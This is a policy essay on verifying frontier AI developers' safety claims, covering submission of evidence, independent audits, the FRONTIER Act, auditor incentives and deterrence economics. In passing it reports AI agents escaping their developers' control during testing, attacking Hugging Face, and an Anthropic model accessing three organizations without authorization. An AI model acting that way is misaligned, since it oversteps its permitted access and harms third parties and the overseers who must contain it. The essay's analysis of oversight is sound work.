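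The samples are raw evidence, which neither California nor New York collects routinely, but five transcripts are too few to catch rare failures reliably. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of runs, five random transcripts have only about a 5% chance of including one. The AI Office would need about 300 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

### The first demands for records

SB 53 produced its first public dispute within weeks. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the required safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first model it was treating as highly capable in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The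 Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on indirect tests. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reports. The Midas Project could raise the dispute from published documents alone, but an outsider would need the records of the indirect tests to judge whether OpenAI's experts had reached a fair conclusion.

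A much larger case followed in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of the models behind the agents. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation and issued a subpoena, as announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued in November.

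Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and SB 53's narrow definition may not have required OpenAI to report them. But nobody can tell how serious they were without the records.

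Those records have been hard to get. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. These are one side's claims, but if they are right, even a subpoena mostly brought the state summaries. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, which is small unless a court counts a great many violations.

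The European Commission also started with documents that companies volunteered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on matters such as security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three organizations.

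*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have no right to the records of some of the most dangerous tests.

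### Secrets, hazards and leaks

Companies object that disclosure can destroy trade secrets. xAI made this argument in December 2025 against a separate California law on training data, the material a model learns from. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". This is a serious objection to publication but a much weaker one to a confidential filing. A test score also reveals less to a competitor than a list of training data would, although a competitor could find it worthwhile to copy from a full record of how testers got a model to perform well.

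New York's redaction rules match California's, including the duty to keep the original for five years. Under both laws the company decides what to black out, and nobody has to compare the published version with the original. A developer could remove an embarrassing result by claiming it would help hackers, and the public couldn't tell. If developers had to file the original with the regulator whenever they published a redacted version, hiding such a result would be riskier.

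Supporters of submission accept that dangerous detail, such as the transcripts of tests for whether a model can help make biological weapons, can't go to the public. They would give it to a few officials with security clearance and publish the score, an outline of the method and the officials' conclusion. Most readers would then have to trust the officials, so the argument that anyone can check the evidence no longer applies to the tests that matter most. This is still better than relying on the developer, because the officials don't profit from the model's release.

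A regulator that holds many companies' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents that the makers of a Covid vaccine had submitted for approval. Some of the documents later appeared online, and the agency found that some of those had been altered before they were posted. A similar leak from an AI regulator could expose unpatched security flaws or instructions for a weapon.

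As precautions, California exempts the internal-use summaries and incident reports from its public-records law and lets staff see reports on internal use only if they have a specific need. Officials could read the most hazardous transcripts on a secure computer at the developer's premises and take away only their notes. That would reduce the risk of theft but make the evidence less valuable, because later readers would depend on the company to keep the files unchanged. The regulator could detect tampering by taking a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if someone edits the file, but this wouldn't restore a file that the company had deleted.

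### Too few readers and too much to read

Evidence deters developers only if someone competent reads it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53's transparency as only partial, because the law produces plenty of disclosure but no check that anyone has understood it. It also finds that California has no dedicated regulator for frontier AI. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the state for having no systematic way to verify compliance and depending on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

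Developers and governments also compete for the same small group of experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. In New York, large developers will each pay a share of the new office's running costs. This steady funding should help the office hire, but the office is unlikely to match what a frontier developer can offer a good engineer.

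A company can also comply while burying the worrying results. Suppose it sends a regulator 40,000 transcripts from 30 tests, and the twelve worrying ones are in a folder labeled "miscellaneous". The regulator could require an index that lists every run with its score and the relevant limit, and a separate file of the worst results. It could also draw its own random samples, because the company might pick harmless ones. AI tools can search the rest much faster than people can, although a regulator would be unwise to rely on a developer's own model to find that developer's mistakes.

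The regulator can sample and search only the records it receives. The team that informally tried a worrying test on an older copy of the model, and then never started the official run, may have left no trace of it in the 40,000 transcripts. Evidence might survive in the company's computing logs or staff messages, but someone would have to go into the company and look for it.

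## The case for an independent auditor who sees the evidence and signs

A developer can open its records to a qualified independent auditor, who promises to keep them confidential and gives the public or a regulator a signed opinion on them. Most of the company's secrets stay secret, as they would with a certificate, but someone who doesn't work for the company has read the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what developers claim about safety and security, and to evaluate developers' practices against relevant standards. They argue that publication can't replace this work, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and because the details often take an expert to interpret.

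### What an auditor's opinion claims

Financial auditors work out where a company's figures are most likely to be wrong, test only a sample of transactions, and ask banks and customers to confirm some of them. They then sign an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, which means high confidence but not a guarantee.

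Accountants also sell a cheaper service than an audit, called a review, after which they say only that they noticed nothing to suggest that the accounts are wrong. Similarly, for AI, "we found no sign that the model can help make a virus" is a much weaker claim than "we have good grounds to believe that it can't". A team with one week and the public version of a model can honestly make only the weaker one.

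A financial auditor can approve a company's accounts, approve them except for one item, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because the company didn't provide enough evidence. An AI auditor might write, "We asked for the logs of tests on earlier versions and did not get them." A company is unlikely to certify that about itself, and a regulator might not notice the gap in a pile of filed documents.

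Suppose a developer claims that no run of its virus test went over the limit. Auditors could compare the published scores with the logs, rerun some of the questions, interview the testers without their managers present, and search the computing records for unregistered runs. They could then sign an opinion that the claim fairly describes the tests the developer ran. The audit would address false claims and selective reporting, but it wouldn't show that the tests were any good.

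### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know how thorough an audit was, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole company, including its unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions.

AAL-1 matches the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At this level, an auditor might conclude that a model performs on certain tests as the developer reported, assuming the developer supplied the right model and accurate records. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements, so they could also draw some conclusions about how the company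 decides on releases or controls the models it uses internally.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-3 would have to take even fewer of the company's assurances on trust. An auditor could rule out deception about something important only at AAL-4. An audit today can therefore catch many misrepresentations, but a clean opinion doesn't prove that there were none, because a company determined to hide a test run might still succeed.

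Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. They propose that each finding list its assumptions and lapse when one stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review, and automated monitoring would cover the time between audits. Without these additions, a yearly audit could reach the public months after the model it covers was released.

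### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). SB 315 is separate from the Illinois bill that offered developers a liability shield. The audits start on 1 January 2028 and cover the same large developers that are subject to California's heavier duties.

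The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 and to explain any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power.

Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except, as in California, those that were reasonable and made in good faith. On a plain reading, the auditor therefore has to compare the developer's public safety claims with its records, which neither California nor New York requires anyone to do.

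The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may forbid note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the files on the developer's premises. The lead auditor signs the report, but no officer of the developer has to sign anything.

The state sees much less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for the report, the developer may still redact it. The attorney general might get the full version with a subpoena, but California's dispute with OpenAI suggests this could take a long time.

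A developer that skips the audit, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law sets no penalty for a careless or dishonest auditor. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession has not yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

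### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, would create two examinations. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license to assess developers' safety practices. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and protections were adequate, and would report at least every six months. Its work would also cover models the company uses only internally.

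The bill gives an IVO access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on what it could examine. The IVO sends the report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer can't edit it before the government sees it. The yearly compliance audit offers less protection, because its report goes to the developer first.

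Sections 4 and 5 of the bill set out these duties. The lead auditor signs the compliance report. The IVO's lead partner must certify that the IVO's report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO is qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that it followed the regulations. Neither section requires an officer of the developer to sign, including whoever decided to release the model.

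The bill is less clear about what developers must file unredacted. Under section 4, a developer that redacts a published document must send the Under Secretary the full version, which California and New York don't require. But the audit provisions in the same section require the developer to send the Under Secretary the redacted audit report, and they allow redactions even when the Under Secretary asks for access. For the IVO's work, the bill is clear that the Under Secretary and the attorney general can demand the full report and the supporting material, which both the IVO and the developer must keep for at least five years. But the underlying test records would reach the government only if someone asked for them.

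An IVO may not knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion. An IVO that does so could lose its license, and its staff might also be prosecuted under the general federal law against lying to the government. But the bill fines only developers, including those that materially misrepresent something when responding to an IVO's findings.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. A plaintiff could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused it. Without some protection, there might be few organizations willing to accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But fear of lawsuits is part of what keeps financial auditors careful.

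The licensing rules partly make up for this. If a model that an IVO verified turns out to have inadequate protections, the Under Secretary must revoke that IVO's license unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives IVOs a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. It may also lead them to list every minor doubt to protect themselves, which would make serious ones harder to find.

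The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties, and Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 315 in its summary as one of the laws the bill is aimed at. If Congress passes the bill before 2028, the first Illinois audit might never happen. Illinois already allows developers to comply with an equivalent federal regime instead of its own rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that, unlike California and New York, Illinois accepts only a federal regime that includes independent audits.

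### The White House accord

Mascellino describes four layers in the accord of September 2026. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

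According to Stan, each of the six companies has since agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, and the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits.

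Donald Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, so companies can miss its dates without breaking the law. A company that falsely announced a successful audit might still violate California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The accord could at least give auditors some practice before Illinois requires audits.

### Following the rules and having good rules

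A compliance audit can't be much better than the rules it checks. Suppose a developer's framework says the company "may consider" pausing if a test suggests its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test does suggest this, and the managers discuss a pause for ten minutes, then decide against it. An auditor who finds the record of the meeting can truthfully report that the company followed its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that such vague wording is common in existing frameworks.

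Compliance audits also give companies a reason to promise less, because an auditor can't find a breach of a rule the company never wrote. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. Its IVOs would go further and judge whether a framework is good enough. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, compares an IVO's assessment to a "crash test" of the product and contrasts it with an audit of whether a lab kept its word.

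But car makers know in advance how fast the test car will go and what it will hit. Under the FRONTIER Act, an organization that wants a license proposes its own tests and methods, which the Under Secretary must find adequate. The organization then uses them to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that the IVO model separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter. The bill only partly separates them, because the tester supplies much of the standard.

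This flexibility is useful while nobody knows which tests are best, but it makes a dishonest opinion hard to expose, because two competent IVOs could honestly disagree about the same model. An opinion on whether the company ran the tests it described is much easier to check, so compliance audits are probably better at deterring misrepresentation. They are worse at preventing a disaster that the company's own rules would have allowed.

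### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the company's accounts for years. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $52 million, more than half for non-audit work. Frontier developers would also choose and pay their auditors under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient with their clients.

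The institute finds the same flaw in proposals for voluntary certification. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program that lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help companies in court without fully shielding them. A certificate that helps defeat a lawsuit is worth a lot of money, so developers would have even more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

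Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars making the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The FRONTIER Act applies the same rules to its compliance audits but leaves most of the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. These rules prevent an outright bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still wants to be hired again next year.

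Auditors also have a reputation to protect, which matters more when they have many clients. Suppose an auditing firm has three clients, each worth $20 million in future fees, and finds a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client and keeps $40 million. If it signs a mild report, it keeps all $60 million unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses everything. On average, the mild report earns more if the chance of exposure is below one in three. For a firm with ten such clients, the chance would have to be below one in ten. There are few frontier developers, so an AI auditor may well have as few clients as the first firm.

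Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable opinion, and wait before taking a job at a company they audited. They also recommend setting up a body to audit the auditors and urgently looking for other ways to pay them.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another way to pay auditors, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

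The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which were randomly chosen to follow new rules. At these plants, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants, which is known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended partly on their accuracy. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

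Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' characters.

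The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters, which were most at risk of regulatory action, made the largest cuts.

This is strong evidence that paying an auditor differently can change what the auditor reports and how the audited company behaves. But the experiment introduced the random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A law that copied only one of them might achieve much less.

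### Applying Gujarat's rules to AI

The Illinois law contains none of the three reforms. The FRONTIER Act has something close to back-checking, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". If the Under Secretary used this power often and chose a different IVO each time, a lenient IVO would face a real risk of being exposed. But developers would still choose and pay their regular IVOs.

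A stricter law could make developers pay into a common fund and have the regulator assign auditors from a licensed list. Random assignment works best when auditors are roughly interchangeable, and AI may not have enough interchangeable auditors. An auditor who knows a lot about biological weapons might know little about cybersecurity. The FRONTIER Act allows IVOs to bring in specialists for part of an assessment, which would help. Frequent changes of auditor would also expose a developer's secrets to more people, though the developer could reduce that risk by keeping the files on its premises.

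It may also be hard to find qualified people with no ties to the industry. Brundage, who leads a new nonprofit institute that promotes AI audits, used to work on policy at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the institute says it has received donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage argues that these donors know the companies' problems and want more accountability. A law that excluded everyone with such ties could leave few people able to do the audits.

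Back-checking is also easier for pollution than for AI. Engineers can measure the same chimney again, but a second team of AI testers may get a different score just because it uses different prompts. The second team could still compare the first auditor's report with the logs and rerun the original prompts on the same version of the model. This would catch an auditor who ignored a bad result, but probably not one who judged the company's safeguards too generously.

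Finally, plant owners in Gujarat had reason to fear the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. In Illinois, a critical audit could lead to a lawsuit and a fine of a few million dollars, but the law gives the state no power to halt a release.

### Letting insurers choose

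The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's risks and lose its own money if it were too lenient. Another essay from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors but isn't rewarded for it. An insurer that covers most of the neighborhood gains much more of the benefit, so it has more reason to encourage the work.

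CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives reasons for doubt, although it is mainly about companies that use AI. Insurers often can't see which models a customer runs or whether its claimed safeguards exist, so they struggle to price the risk. CSIS adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would let insurers discipline their customers.

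Catastrophes are especially hard to handle through insurance. If a policy pays out at most $10 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $20 billion or $1 trillion. And because such disasters are rare, an insurer that charges too little and checks too little could profit for many years before anyone noticed the mistake.

Insurers would also need someone to inspect the developer, so compulsory insurance would mostly change who hires the auditor. This could still be an improvement, because an auditor who missed a serious problem would cost the insurer that hired it money. Brundage told Fortune that large businesses might also demand audits before they buy AI models. Those buyers would have good reason to ask whether a model works and is safe for them, but less reason to pay to find out whether it could help a stranger build a weapon.

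## When a false statement pays: penalty, detection, proof and conscience

Certification, submission and audit are all meant to make a false safety statement a bad choice for the person making it. How bad a choice it is depends on what that person would gain, how likely someone is to find out, what would happen then, and how much the person minds lying. Signatures and evidence mostly affect different factors.

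### The lie as a gamble

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. On this view, offenders can have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in what they stand to gain and lose.

Becker worked with a single probability, that of conviction. For a false certificate it helps to split this in two, because discovering that a statement is false is not the same as proving that the signer knew. A false statement then pays if

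G > p × q × F + m

G is what the signer gains from the falsehood. The chance that someone discovers it is p, and q is the chance that a prosecutor can then prove the signer knew it was false. F is the punishment, including fines, prison and a lost career, measured in the same units as G. The signer's aversion to lying, m, applies even if nobody finds out.

The moral cost of lying comes from a different branch of economics. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Navin Kartik, 2008) models people who can lie but bear a cost when they do. That cost can come from penalties if the lie is discovered, the work of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying itself.

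Certification mainly raises q, F and m. A signed statement records what the officer claimed and when, the law can attach a personal penalty to it, and signing may make lying feel worse. Disclosure mainly raises p, because more people can compare the claim with the records. It also makes faking harder, which the formula leaves out, because a developer would have to invent thousands of consistent test transcripts instead of writing a one-sentence false summary.

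### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a false statement is worth 150 to an officer, the punishment is 1,000, and the officer has no conscience, so m is zero. Without either tool, outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the falsehood and, if they do, a 20% chance of proving that the officer knew the statement was false. A signature raises the chance of proof to 80%, and disclosure raises the chance of discovery to 50%.

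| Arrangement | p | q | Expected punishment | Does a lie worth 150 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 | Yes |
| Signature only | 0.05 | 0.8 | 40 | Yes |
| Disclosure only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | Yes |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.8 | 400 | No |

Only a signature combined with required disclosure deters this officer. Because the formula multiplies p by q, each tool adds more to the expected punishment when the other is in place. The signature adds 30 if the evidence stays secret, but 300 if the company has to submit it.

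In practice the two tools overlap. Submitted records may show who opened a worrying report, which helps prove that person knew about the problem. An engineer who has to sign a sub-certification may report the problem instead of signing, which makes discovery more likely. An audit also raises p, but only if the auditor reports what it finds. If an auditor has a 50% chance of finding the falsehood but reports only one finding in four, p is 0.125, and the expected punishment is only 100 even with a signature.

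### When one tool is enough

One tool is enough to deter a lie that is worth little. A signature alone deters a lie worth 30, and disclosure alone deters one worth 80. Even using both does not deter a lie worth 500.

A signature alone could also deter the lie worth 150 if the punishment rose from 1,000 to more than 3,750. Better proof alone wouldn't be enough, because with a punishment of 1,000 and a 5% chance of discovery, the expected punishment can't exceed 50 even if proof is certain.

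Becker's analysis offers some support for relying on certificates backed by long prison terms, and is probably the best economic argument for it. Catching people takes investigators and courts, while a harsher sentence can look cheap, so a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely. If offenders dislike risk, this also deters them better. A 4% chance of losing 4,000 and a 16% chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected loss, but a cautious person fears the first more.

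But Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. If raising F to 4,000 halved the chance of proof from 80% to 40%, the expected punishment would be only 80. Offenders who enjoy risk also respond more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Chief executives of AI companies may be more cautious than these offenders, though they have usually taken risks to reach that position.

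Disclosure alone could deter the same lie if it raised the chance of discovery above 75%. A much smaller increase would be enough if the law didn't require proof of knowledge. Under strict liability, q would be close to 1, so a 50% chance of discovery would produce an expected punishment of 500. The European Union's fines for misleading replies are closer to strict liability because they require only negligence.

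The result also depends on whose gain and whose punishment the formula includes. SB 53's maximum fine for a violation is less than one day's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. A false statement that brought a release forward by a week could easily be worth more than the fine, even if discovery and proof were certain. An officer personally gains much less, perhaps a bonus and a rise in the value of some shares, so a personal penalty can deter a lie that would be profitable for the company.

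### Why honest companies suffer from cheap lies

In Kartik's model, an informed sender wants a listener to believe that things are better than they are. If the sender loses nothing by lying and the two sides' interests differ widely, the listener learns nothing. If the loss is extremely large, the sender tells almost the whole truth, as in the unraveling argument for disclosure. Between these extremes, nearly everyone exaggerates, including people who would rather be honest, and listeners allow for it.

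Suppose every developer adds ten points to its model's safety score, and readers know this and subtract ten. If a developer whose model scores 70 reports 70, readers will take the score to be 60. The developer has to report 80 for readers to arrive at the true score. If the scale ends at 100, every developer with a true score of 90 or more reports 100, and readers can't tell a 91 from a 99.

Developers exaggerate less when lying has worse consequences for them, so penalties can make their statements more informative even if the state rarely convicts anyone. The safest developers have the most to gain, because they are the ones who can't otherwise distinguish themselves from merely good competitors. In a laboratory experiment on this kind of communication, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found that Kartik's model fitted people's behavior best. But the model assumes that listeners know how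 much to discount what they hear, and readers of system cards may not.

### Not knowing and not testing

The formula assumes that the officer knows the truth and that a test has produced it. An officer or a company can avoid both.

In the worked example, the officer faced an expected punishment of 400 with both tools in place. If she discourages her staff from telling her about borderline results, a prosecutor's chance of proving she knew the statement was false might fall from 80% to 10%. That cuts the expected punishment to 50, which is again less than she gains from the false statement. Her conscience may also bother her less, since she never says anything she knows is untrue.

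A negligence standard would restore some of the deterrence. If it brought q back up to 60%, the expected punishment would be 300. Disclosure also helps, because an officer who has to submit the full register of test runs and sign the covering letter will have trouble claiming she never saw the register.

Disclosure gives developers a different incentive, to avoid testing. Suppose a developer thinks a new virus test is equally likely to go well or badly. A good result would be worth 100 to the company, and a bad one would cost it 200 by delaying the release. If the company can hide both a bad result and the fact that it ran the test, the test is worth 50 on average. If it has to submit every result, the test loses 50 on average, so the company doesn't run it. Neither the public nor the company then learns of any problem the test would have found, which the company might otherwise have quietly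 fixed.

In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) find that when sellers may keep test results private, they are pushed to test and publish because buyers are suspicious of silence. If a rule makes sellers reveal any results they have, silent sellers can credibly say they never tested.

Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to gather information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. A seller who can hide bad news may pay for tests mainly in the hope of finding good news to advertise. But Shavell was analyzing sales, where the information matters to the buyer and seller, while a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons matters to millions of other people.

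Shavell's conclusion also weakens if sellers know more than buyers even before the sellers investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure then no longer produces the best outcome. AI developers usually have this advance knowledge, because they have seen how earlier versions behaved and can often guess which official tests to avoid.

A duty to disclose must therefore be paired with a duty to test. In the example, a company that must run the virus test can no longer avoid the expected loss of 50 by staying ignorant. A regulator could get a similar result by treating a missing test as a failed one. The company would then run the test, because skipping it would cost 200 and running it would cost 50 on average.

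The duty must also cover the quality of the test, because a company could otherwise satisfy it with a few easy questions and no elicitation. *Test Design*, an economic analysis of certification, finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A developer that chooses its own test therefore has good reason to pick one that lets it report little more than a pass. The paper also finds that a planner acting for society could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

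### Does signing make people more honest?

The analysis so far has assumed that the officer has no conscience. If signing made most people reluctant to lie, certification could work even without much chance of detection. For some years there seemed to be an easy way to do this. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that people cheated less if they signed a promise of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom.

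The evidence came from two small laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. In the laboratory, people reported their own performance on a task and were paid based on what they reported. In the field experiment, customers reported their cars' mileage, and those who signed at the top apparently reported driving about 2,400 more miles. This looked like honesty because high mileage can raise the price of insurance.

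The laboratory result did not replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 participants. Its seven authors included all five from the original paper. One study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, and the position of the signature made almost no difference.

In the field data, Kristal and colleagues noticed that the two groups' mileages had already differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment. They suspected that the insurer hadn't assigned customers at random, and posted the data online. Anonymous researchers downloaded the file, and in August 2021 they and Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, showed that someone had fabricated the data.

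Supposedly, as many customers had driven 40,000 miles between readings as had driven 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. People who write down their mileage often round it, but the second set of readings had no more round numbers than chance would produce. Half of the first readings for one column of cars were in a different font and were slightly altered copies of the other half. Nobody could tell from the file who had done it. The journal retracted the paper that September, according to a statement by one of its authors on the website Many Co-Authors (2023).

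The episode is also evidence about p. The averages showed only an odd difference that might have been innocent. The fabrication became clear from the raw file, nine years after five researchers had put their names to the paper. It took skilled volunteers to notice the problem, and a more careful forger might have escaped, but the case shows how hard it is to fake detailed records convincingly.

It doesn't show that signatures are useless, though, because Kristal and colleagues compared two places to sign and stressed that they were making no claim about signing versus not signing. The best evidence on that question is a much larger experiment by Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, released in 2024 as *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*.

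The experiment had 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States. They earned a little money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount as a "tax" to the Red Cross. The researchers knew the true incomes but didn't punish anyone for lying. They randomly assigned each participant one of 21 honesty oaths or no oath, and those with an oath either ticked a box or typed it out.

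Without an oath, people reported 82.3% of their income on average. The oaths raised this by an average of 3.9 percentage points, a small effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect. In the most effective one, people promised to give honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". It raised the figure by an estimated 8.5 points, or 7.4 after a correction for luck, which often inflates the best of many results. The share of people who lied at all fell from 31.3% to 18.5%.

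An oath that described misreporting as forbidden did nearly as well. Oaths that appealed to honor, trust or being an honest person did little. The ranking is only suggestive, because no wording was reliably better than a plain promise to give honest information. The experts who designed the oaths couldn't predict the ranking.

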